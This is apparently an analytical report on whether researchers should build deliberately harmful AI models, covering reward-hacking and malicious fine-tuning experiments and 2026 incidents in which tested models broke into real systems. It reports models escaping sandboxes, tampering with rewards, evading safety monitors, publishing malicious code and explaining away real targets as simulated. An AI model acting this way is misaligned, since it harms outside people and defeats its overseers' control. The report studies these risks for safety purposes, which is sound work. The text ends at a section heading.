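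The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated computers inside and outside the company. It would tamper with the system that set its reward. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a copy of the model from before this training and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved as much as the model did after the training. The earlier copy is the most useful comparison because the two copies differed only in the extra training. Unrealistically easy simulations cannot explain the difference, since every model faced the same ones.

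The extra training could still have had an effect just by being more training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a separate experiment that helps rule this out. Two models trained on tasks with loopholes that rewarded cheating were then given coding tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions. They cheated on 52% and 13% of these tasks, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% when the models had ordinary coding training instead. The difference was much smaller for the second model, and cheating on a coding test is very different from attacking a company. But the results suggest that the loopholes, rather than training in general, caused most of the increase.

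Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at a task. The experiment supports the claim that this can happen, but the announcement gives no rates, so it is unclear whether the model attacked in most runs or only a few. A language model also simulated the computer network and might have let an attack succeed that a real firewall would block, so the results are stronger evidence of the model's willingness to attack than of its ability.

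The experiment does not establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic hypothesises that flawed training was part of the cause, and says that cheating is not the only source of such behaviour. The better results from its public models are only mildly reassuring, because Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. A Claude model can therefore act harmfully without 80 bad environments in a row.

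The company also reports that training designed to encourage good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating, but the evidence from *It's Just a Small Weapon* is mixed. On one test, the two models' cheating rates were 26% and 24% after added training on a written set of principles, compared with 37% for both after added training on ordinary conversation. On another test, the models trained on the principles cheated as much as those trained on conversation, or more.

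### A model trained for the greatest dangerous capability

A helpful-only version shows what a model can already do, but an attacker who has the weights could train the model to do more. Wallace and colleagues tried this kind of training on OpenAI's gpt-oss models before the company published the weights in 2025.

OpenAI researchers applied the company's own training methods to the more capable of its two gpt-oss models, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to answer biological questions with the help of a web browser and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

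The released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer. The maliciously fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of the four main biology tests, by a single point.

The hacking practice made little difference. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the more realistic simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses that more hacking puzzles might not have fixed, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

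OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help that would enable them to create known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered models had not reached High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary model, but it did not release the altered versions.

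Wallace and colleagues also estimated marginal harm by comparing gpt-oss with open models from other companies. They found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. They had not maliciously fine-tuned the other companies' models, so the comparison probably exaggerated the harm gpt-oss would add. But they warn that if developers rely on marginal harm, a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a very dangerous level.

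A worst-case test also cannot prove that nobody could do worse. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small sets of training examples and gave the model simple tools. They did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their result is best read as the most that one skilled team achieved in the time it had. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other ways to modify a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model, and recommends treating this kind of test as a necessary step before releasing weights.

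The drug-design experiment by Urbina and co-authors (2022) needed far less work. They took a program that designed possible medicines and changed it to reward toxicity, when it normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided drug design, the program generated tens of thousands of molecules in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic.

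The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the program, but not whether the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted, because nobody made or tested them. OpenAI's team had to gather data and run further training for modest gains in dangerous ability. Urbina and co-authors could use knowledge already in the program, because a program that avoids poisons must have some way to recognise them.

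### The objection from artificiality

Many of these models misbehave because people trained or instructed them to. Playing a villain on request demonstrates that a model can follow instructions, and giving malicious answers after training on thousands of them demonstrates that it can learn from examples. Sceptics can fairly say that we learn little from either about a model whose developers were trying to make it behave well.

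The auditing results give this objection some support. If a tool works well on faults introduced through documents and poorly on faults introduced through conversations, we have little reason to expect it to work on a fault that arose by accident. Some studies of reward hacking also involve more coaching than they first appear to. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave models 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted in the instructions at how to cheat. It also trained other models on a version without the loopholes, so it could still measure the effect of learning to cheat, but not how often a model would have discovered the cheats unaided.

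The best reply comes from cases in which nobody coached the model. In February 2026, during the real training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments. OpenAI's helpful-only model also surprised the people who had trained it when it recommended suicide.

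Models can learn bad habits even from harmless examples. Africa and Mani trained some models on conversations in which a user gave a correct answer to a math problem and the model confirmed it. When users later gave wrong answers, these models tended to confirm those too. The training conversations contained no false statements, but a model could match all of them by always agreeing.

Excess disclaimers and agreement with bad arithmetic are much less serious than an attack on a company's servers. Anthropic's August experiment helps connect the two because its environments came from real training and rewarded cheating on tasks, rather than supplying scripts for the later attacks. The experiment was still artificial in one important way, because the researchers selected 80 flawed environments and trained the model on all of them, while a developer trying to avoid cheating would remove as many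 as it could find.

There may also be no completely uncoached models. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work that training a model on documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat could make it either more or less likely to cheat, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating. Developers train models on large amounts of public writing, which includes many such discussions, so a model might learn about cheating before anyone offers it a loophole.

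How much it matters that testers created a model's harmful behaviour deliberately depends on what they want to learn. Such a model is a realistic test of defences against someone who poisons training data or fine-tunes a stolen model, because that person also creates the harmful behaviour on purpose. Testers can also reasonably use one to check whether a detection method works at all, since a method that misses an obvious planted fault needs fixing.

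The objection is much stronger against attempts to predict how often models will go wrong by accident, because researchers would need to know how much bad training it takes. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for insecure code it took 75%. A similar experiment on cheating could mix different proportions of flawed environments into otherwise normal training and record the proportion at which serious misconduct first appears.

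## Whether building a harmful model can be justified

An experiment can teach researchers something useful and still be too dangerous to run. By building harmful models, researchers have discovered weak auditing tools and unexpected side effects of training. But a thief could copy such a model, or a careless colleague could connect it to the internet. People who favour building these models and people who want limits mostly accept both points, but they disagree about how large the danger is and how much testers could learn by safer means.

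### Lessons from medicine and computer security

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) argue that defenders need to know how somebody might make AI malevolent on purpose, because armies, criminals and doomsday cults might all try. They draw on computer security, where researchers publish papers on how to attack systems as well as how to protect them, and this exchange helps defenders keep up. Hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make AI safe, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how to make it malevolent.

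In *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, Yampolskiy compares the work to medicine, where researchers study how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them. He thinks AI made dangerous on purpose is the hardest kind to defend against, partly because it is likely to have every other kind of safety problem.

Both comparisons support studying malevolent AI more clearly than they support making it. A medical researcher can usually study diseases that people already have, without creating a new one. Pistono and Yampolskiy described in general terms how someone might build a malevolent AI, but built nothing themselves. They withheld any design details that would be useful to criminals, were not obvious, and could not be fixed quickly.

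AI differs most from ordinary software in how quickly it can be repaired. A software company can often release a fix within days, which makes a published attack much less useful. But a harmful model stays harmful after researchers have learned from it, and nobody can fix a stolen copy.

### The need for real specimens

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and co-authors make the most direct case for building harmful models. They worried about AI that behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues a different goal after release. When they wrote, nobody had strong evidence that this happened. Ordinary tests could not show whether it did, because a model that was good at deception would pass them. If researchers build a model that they know is deceptive, they can test which proposed remedies work on it.

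The researchers planned to start by giving the model as much help as it needed, such as explicit instructions to deceive, and then gradually remove that help. An experiment that needs a lot of help shows only that the behaviour is possible. If the behaviour appears even when developers have designed the training to prevent it, the danger is much more immediate.

The results would be useful whether or not the researchers succeeded in making a deceptive model. If deception proved very hard to produce, developers could worry about it less. If it proved easy, they would have a warning and a model to test remedies on. Developers would also be reassured if ordinary safety training removed the deception from every model built to deceive. Hubinger and co-authors doubted that it would, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, published the following year, supported their doubts.

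Hubinger and co-authors also hoped that undeniable demonstrations of AI deception would help companies and governments agree on expensive precautions, such as a pause in building larger models. Scientific agreement about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had similarly made it easier for governments to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts those chemicals.

They took seriously the objection that the specimens might themselves do harm, and gave several replies:

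- No existing model was capable enough to cause serious harm, even if researchers made it deceptive.
- The researchers would only fine-tune existing models, which they did not expect to add much ability.
- They would not release the results, so a model could do damage only by influencing the researchers or breaking out of its data centre.
- Starting early would let them use the smallest models in which each failure could occur.

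These were good replies in 2023, but the most important of them would only hold for a time. Hubinger and co-authors themselves wrote that people should reconsider the objections once the research had made some progress. Since then, models have become far more capable at cyber tasks, and Claude models have gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A small model that gives bad medical advice still could not do much damage by itself. Nobody can safely assume the same of the Opus-class model that Anthropic trained on flawed environments, so it mattered that the company gave that model only simulated tools.

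Small models are also less informative. Training on insecure code, for example, produced misaligned answers much more often in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o. Researchers who had used only the weaker model as a precaution would have underestimated the problem in the stronger one.

### Models that a company will release anyway

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a different kind of experiment, testing whether GPT-4 could acquire money and copy itself. Critics called the test reckless. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, replied in 2023 that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than OpenAI's planned release of the same model. He thought developers faced a larger risk from underestimating a model than from an accident while testing it.

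Defenders of the test added that OpenAI's staff and some of its customers had already been using GPT-4 with less supervision than ARC provided. In *The ethics of AI red-teaming*, Cotra similarly argues that if society has decided it is fine with "unleashing millions of spam bots", it should at least study what they can do.

A test that is safer than the release can still be a bad idea. Suppose that a release has a probability *R* of causing a disaster and that the test has a probability *T* of causing one itself. Let *d* be the chance that the test reveals the danger in time for the developer to prevent it. Without the test, the risk is *R*. With the test, it is about *T* + (1 − *d*)*R* when the risks are small. The test therefore reduces the total risk only if:

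*T* < *d* × *R*

If the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and the test would let the developer prevent it 10% of the time, the test must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. If the developer will release the model unchanged whatever the testers find, the test can't prevent a disaster and only adds risk. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to withhold a model, although developers can also respond to findings by improving safeguards. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when the developer has agreed beforehand which results would delay the release or change the product.

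The argument does not cover a model that testers have made worse on purpose. If the bank's testers train a model to commit fraud, they create something that would not otherwise exist and that nobody plans to release, so they cannot excuse its risk by pointing to the larger risk of a release.

Christiano called fine-tuning a riskier approach and said ARC had to be careful with research resembling gain-of-function work. He expected ARC to discuss the trade-offs more publicly and take more advice as models became more intelligent. ARC's researchers expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents, even if the training didn't target dangerous skills.

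A developer has a somewhat stronger case for building a harmful version of a model if it plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone with enough skill and computing power could then make a similar one. This makes OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss easier to defend than the same experiment on a model that the company meant to keep private. But the defence would no longer have applied if OpenAI had found the altered models extremely dangerous and cancelled the release, because it would then have held files that no outsider could make.

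Cotra's argument similarly depends on the product being released whether or not testers study it. A few companies made most of the decisions about release, and society did not vote for millions of spam bots. Her argument gives testers a good reason to study the product, but it gives the company no reason to release it.

### The case for limits

In his post on dw2, Wood imagines test software that is cleverer than the red team expected. A mistyped setting or incomplete prompt might briefly open a hole in the barrier around it, and once outside, the software might evade every attempt to track it and shut it down. He accepts that red teams will try to be careful, but doubts they can think of every possibility when researchers only partly understand the systems they are testing.

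This objection is stronger than a general worry about accidents. Researchers build harmful models because they cannot predict how AI will behave, and the same ignorance makes their estimates of the danger unreliable. They did not foresee emergent misalignment or the suicide advice from OpenAI's helpful-only model. Both appeared as text, which a researcher could read and delete, but an agent with working tools might complete an unexpected action before anyone had read about it.

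Another critic has compared building model organisms to testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation. The critic was responding to a proposal that included long tasks in live environments, which could produce the most dangerous type of misalignment. The critic wanted more discussion of the risks and more work on theory.

The comparison with bomb tests is too strong for most harmful models. A bomb test can spread fallout even when it goes as planned, while a model that flatters imaginary users on an isolated computer hurts nobody unless something goes wrong. The comparison is fairer when testers put a malicious agent in a live environment, because a successful experiment can then do harm. Theory is also a poor substitute for some of this work, since researchers had not anticipated emergent misalignment from theory.

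A critic of ARC's test conceded that GPT-4 was probably not dangerous, but thought the test set a terrible precedent. Testers who get used to weak precautions with harmless models may still be using them when they test a dangerous one. Since the test is meant to find out whether the model is dangerous, they would not know in advance that they needed stronger precautions.

Some critics therefore want testers to set a stopping point before the work begins. One critic, discussing ARC's test, wanted testers to commit to stopping once models became so frightening that it would be better not to make them more frightening, even if nobody else yet believed the testers. A team that leaves this decision until later may find it harder to stop, because it will have spent months on the project and may have another interesting experiment to run.

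The same critic warned that powerful methods might leak, but that if the methods were too weak, a criminal might easily go much further than the testers had. A red team cannot remove one of these dangers without increasing the other.

Pistono and Yampolskiy also give a reason not to trust people like themselves. Their list of those who might create malevolent AI includes unethical AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding and keep their jobs, and people who deny that AI is dangerous and become careless while trying to prove their point.

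Alarming results attract attention and money, and the researchers who would benefit also decide how harmful the model needs to be. This is a problem even if they are honest. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* called for demonstrations that other researchers would consider worthy of the journal *Nature*, and it advertised jobs at Anthropic for people who wanted to produce them. The advertisement does not weaken the scientific argument, but it suggests that somebody with nothing to gain from the results should approve the experiments.

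### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Wood and Christiano both compare this work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists study the danger a pathogen could pose by giving it new abilities. The research may help scientists predict how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines, but the altered pathogen may also escape and start an outbreak.

In 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Laboratories that continued the work risked losing future funding for any project. According to an account that dw2 quotes, the pause affected 18 studies. The pause followed laboratory mistakes unrelated to gain-of-function research. Staff had failed to inactivate anthrax samples, found unrecorded smallpox samples and injected a chicken with the wrong strain of influenza. In 2017 the government published guidance, known as P3CO, for reviewing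 research on potential pandemic pathogens, and it lifted the pause that December.

A policy issued in 2024 would have combined this review with separate rules for other biological research that people could misuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

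The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was published more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines by outcome. The ban covers research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

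Scientists can still get federal money for work that might produce such a result, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure the ban does not cover it. If funded work may have violated the ban, the lead scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no such concern. Government agencies had 180 days to write detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of federally funded work continues until the guidance and reviews are in place.

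Reactions to the policy were mixed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared that vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would fund. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that a microbiologists' society warned the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks.

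AI laboratories could still borrow much from this system. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that the new policy relies less on lists of named pathogens than the old one did. AI rules would also need to describe outcomes, because a list of dangerous models would go out of date within months. The duty to stop and report would suit experiments such as those on emergent misalignment, where researchers set out to create one fault and got several. The mistakes that led to the 2014 pause are also relevant, because AI staff can send files to the wrong server just as biology staff can mislabel samples.

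But pathogens and models differ in ways that matter for policy. A virus spreads without help, while a large stolen model needs someone to provide expensive hardware. On the other hand, the owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. The thief can then send perfect copies to thousands of people.

Models are easier to contain than viruses in some respects and harder in others. A model does nothing while no one is running it, and testers can study it with simulated tools, whereas a biologist cannot learn how a virus spreads after removing its ability to infect. But a capable agent can look for gaps in a laboratory's defences, which a virus cannot do. An agent trained to cheat might look for them even if no one told it to escape.

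The marginal harm also varies much more among models than among viruses. A new virus that spreads easily could cause an outbreak that would otherwise be impossible. The 56 models in AuditBench came from an open model that anyone can download and retrain, so leaking them would add very little danger. Leaking a helpful-only version of a company's most capable model could add a great deal, because criminals may have nothing as good.

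Many harmful models have not gained a function in the biological sense. Fine-tuning a model to flatter its users changes what it tends to do but leaves its abilities much as they were. Gain-of-function rules are a better guide for experiments that try to increase a dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Applying those rules to every model organism would hold up a lot of fairly harmless research.

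The 2026 policy would also fail to cover most comparable AI experiments. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research uses software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy covers a scientist who proposes to create or modify one of those agents, but not the model that designed it. The government plans only to have a group of officials monitor work that combines AI and biology.

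The policy also depends heavily on federal funding, which university biologists need and AI companies mostly do not. According to its own text, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for privately funded work as something for officials to explore.

### A decision at the bank

Suppose the bank has a monitor, a program that watches its agent's payments and blocks any that look like theft. The testers want to train a fraud model to see whether it can get play money past the monitor. They estimate a 20% chance that it will expose a flaw whose repair would save the bank $5 million. The expected benefit is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million.

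If the fraud model leaks, criminals could use it against other banks. Suppose that this would add $500 million to what they could steal with the tools they already have. The experiment breaks even when the expected harm equals the expected benefit:

leak probability = $1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

If the chance of a leak is higher than that, the bank should not build the model, even by this simple calculation.

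But the testers could also tell an ordinary model to play a fraudster. Suppose the role-playing model would find the flaw 15% of the time, and that a leak of its instructions would add almost no harm. If the fraud model would find the flaw whenever the role-playing model would, using the fraud model raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points. That improvement is worth $250,000, so the break-even probability falls to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If training the fraud model costs $150,000, the probability falls to 0.02%.

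The testers are unlikely to know the chance of a leak this precisely. They would need about 6,000 similar projects without a leak to rule out a rate above 0.05%, by the shortcut used for clean test results. They have no such record, so they have to rely on judgement.

Uncertainty about the probability of a leak also makes the risk worse than it may first appear. Suppose the testers consider probabilities of 0.003%, 0.03% and 0.3% equally likely. The middle figure is below the 0.05% limit, but the calculation should use the average, which is 0.11%, more than twice the limit. Even if containment is probably excellent, a small chance that it is poor can push the average over the limit.

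The calculation also leaves out whether each outcome can be reversed. If the bank postpones the experiment, it may suffer some fraud in the meantime, but it can run the experiment next year with a better sandbox. If the fraud model leaks, the bank can never get every copy back. Testers should therefore give some weight to keeping their options open, especially if they could first learn more about the danger from a weaker experiment.

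Most of the harm would also fall on people who had no say. Suppose a leak would cost the bank itself $10 million in fines and lost business. Managers who considered only the bank's money would accept a leak probability of up to 2.5%, 50 times the limit that counts everyone's losses. Even under the stricter limit, the bank's gains can offset the losses of strangers who never agreed to the risk and would get none of the savings. Someone who thinks consent matters could reject the experiment even if its expected benefit exceeded its expected harm.

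Other banks may make the same decision. If 100 banks each built a fraud model with a 0.05% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. The banks might also find many of the same flaws, so the risk would grow faster than the knowledge gained.

The testers can improve these odds by changing the model's design. They could train it on an invented payments system that works unlike any real one, and build a copy of the monitor for that system. Suppose this reduces the added harm from a leak to $5 million and the chance of finding the flaw to 18%. The fraud model is then 3 percentage points more likely to find the flaw than the role-playing model, an improvement worth $150,000. Ignoring training costs, the break-even leak probability rises from 0.05% to 3%. The redesigned model is less useful but much easier to justify, and the decision no longer depends on an estimate that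 nobody can check.

### Conditions for building

The bank example and the arguments on both sides suggest six conditions. They have different amounts of support:

| Condition | What testers should establish | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A safer experiment would not answer the question well enough | Hubinger and co-authors rely on it when they argue that remedies need real specimens; the critic who prefers theory doubts that the work meets it |
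| Least harmful design | The model has only the fault and the skills that the experiment needs | Hubinger and co-authors accept much of it by choosing small models and fine-tuning |
| Limited capability | A leaked or escaped copy would add little harm | Hubinger and co-authors relied on it in 2023; Wood doubts that testers can always judge it |
| Containment | The model cannot reach outside systems, and outsiders cannot take it | Supporters and critics both accept it, but Wood doubts that it can be perfect |
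| A stopping rule | Testers have written down in advance which results will end the work | Some critics insist on it; Hubinger and co-authors promise only to reconsider later |
| Outside approval | Someone who gains nothing from the result has agreed to the experiment | Pistono and Yampolskiy favour expert oversight boards; Christiano wanted more outside advice but did not promise to ask permission |

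These conditions are still needed despite Cotra's argument and Christiano's comparison with a planned release, because both concern products the public will encounter anyway.

At the bank, necessity means that the testers should try the role-playing model first. They should train a fraud model only if the role-playing model refuses the task, performs too badly to challenge the monitor, or leaves an important question unanswered. A more dramatic demonstration for the board of directors would not justify training one.

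The testers could check the limit on capability by trying the fraud model on a second invented bank with a different payments system. If the model stole money there too, a leak would be more dangerous than they had assumed. They could include that result in the stopping rule, along with any attempt to leave the sandbox. They would write the rule before training began, so they would not have to argue about it after an exciting result.

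The 2022 drug-design experiment shows why a stopping rule is useful even when the work is quick. Urbina and co-authors arguably had their answer once the program proposed a known chemical weapon, and the thousands of further molecules increased the danger more than they strengthened the evidence.

Outside approval addresses the problem Yampolskiy identified, since the people who want the result would no longer be the only ones deciding whether it is worth the risk. It is also the best available substitute for consent from the other banks and their customers, whom the testers cannot ask one by one. The approver should see the estimate of harm to outsiders as well as the expected savings, and should know about similar experiments elsewhere.

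Applying all these conditions to every harmful model would be excessive. A researcher who tells a public chatbot to play a villain in a simulated office doesn't need review by an outside board. Fine-tuning a small open model to give bad car-repair advice probably needs only a colleague's review and a secure place to keep the file. A model trained to be as good as possible at biological or cyber attacks should meet every condition. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for the altered gpt-oss models, but it is an internal group, so its review doesn't meet the requirement for independent review.

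The hardest case is a highly capable model that researchers train to deceive and then give real tools. The argument of Hubinger and co-authors applies especially strongly here, because this model would be the most realistic one for testing remedies. But it fails the condition of limited capability, and a leak could be so disastrous that no laboratory could show that the probability of one is below the break-even level. Researchers should not build such a system while simulated tools or a weaker model could answer part of the question, even if with less certainty.

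## How tests are kept from harming real systems

Those who defend building harmful models and those who want limits on it agree that a model under test should not be able to reach outside systems. In 2026, AI developers and a government institute found that several models had reached them anyway. These models were commercial products or candidates for release, not models built to do harm, and they were being tested for hacking skill with some of their safeguards switched off.

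### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. Outside firms build some of the tests, and one of them, Irregular, built the exercises that led to all four break-ins. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The model was told it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which noticed the open connection.

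The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released products. They did have their usual safety training, so they were not helpful-only models. A run is one attempt by a model at an exercise, and seven runs ended in a break-in:

| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Changed settings on an outside system and read one person's private information | The model used up its budget |
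| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took user data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems ran, and entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered one company's system | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

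Mythos 5 put its package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers get most of their Python software. PyPI removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. That was fortunate, because the package would also have run on an ordinary programmer's computer. Even so, one of the companies leaked credentials that let the model into the company's database.

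On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three break-ins, the earliest dating from April. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed an intruder.

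The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of records from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious.

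### One run in 23,500

The first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The seventh is excluded because it was not among those runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 similar tests should expect about four break-ins, with a 99% chance of at least one. A company that tests on this scale therefore has to plan for failures that any individual tester is unlikely ever to see.

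Spot checks are a poor way to find rare break-ins. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records after the tests ended. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random and missed nothing in them, the chance of seeing any of the six break-ins would have been about 4%.

The rate of one in 23,500 is less precise than it looks, because four of the six runs used the same exercise and attacked the same company, whose name happened to resemble that of the fictional target. If those four runs are counted as one incident, the rate is three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000. This clustering makes prevention easier, because finding the fault in an exercise before its first run can prevent the same accident in every later run.

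The rate also depends on whether the model can reach the internet. The UK's AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in hacking tests for which AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one episode in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

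Nine in 43 is about one in five, nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's search. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers many models and exercises and may include many runs in which the model never had a usable connection. But the difference suggests that Anthropic's low rate was due more to closed networks than to good behavior by the models.

### Open by mistake, open on purpose, and broken open

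Everyone meant the network in Irregular's exercises to be sealed, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet. Testing each route to the internet before the exercises started would have exposed the connection.

The same test would not have helped AISI, which knew that its network was open. Internet access makes a hacking test more realistic, because real attackers look things up and download tools. But it also leaves the model's own restraint as the main protection for outsiders, and the model had been told to carry out attacks. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

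Tests unrelated to hacking can go wrong in the same way. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model used the page's form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip from a supposed witness. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

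Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases on live websites, including the false tip. Government agencies ran some of these sites. The company says the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the break-ins. They still cast some doubt on the idea that only dangerous tests need containment, because filling in web forms would not have seemed dangerous.

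In OpenAI's case, the sandbox was closed, but the models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw. Checking the settings would have found nothing wrong. A laboratory can protect itself against such flaws only by adding barriers behind the first and watching for attempts to get through.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its first report, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three then known to be involved, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

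By 31 August Anthropic also blamed the models. It now thought they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims on what the models wrote about themselves.

Several experiments led to this change. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from its run, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but did so far less often when that would have interfered with the task.

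The researchers also reran the test from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, editing the record to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the original plan only when a line in the record explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

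The encouraging result from the internal research model did not replicate well either. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now says the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

Reruns begin in the middle of a long attack, and a model may continue partly because the record shows that it has already been attacking. The percentages therefore do not predict what it would do from a fresh start. AI graders classified most of the replies, so the comparisons between edited and unedited records are more reliable than any single percentage, since the same grader judged both.

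The revised explanation matters because correcting the statement telling the models there was no internet may not be enough to stop the attacks. If a model can see that a target is probably real and attack it anyway, testers need controls that work without its cooperation.

Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage, although the later version is less flattering to the company than the first. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but its autumn publications on Anthropic covered other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's August risk report. A larger METR report on 5 November examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes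 that this report is separate from the incident investigation. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### What Anthropic now requires of its partners

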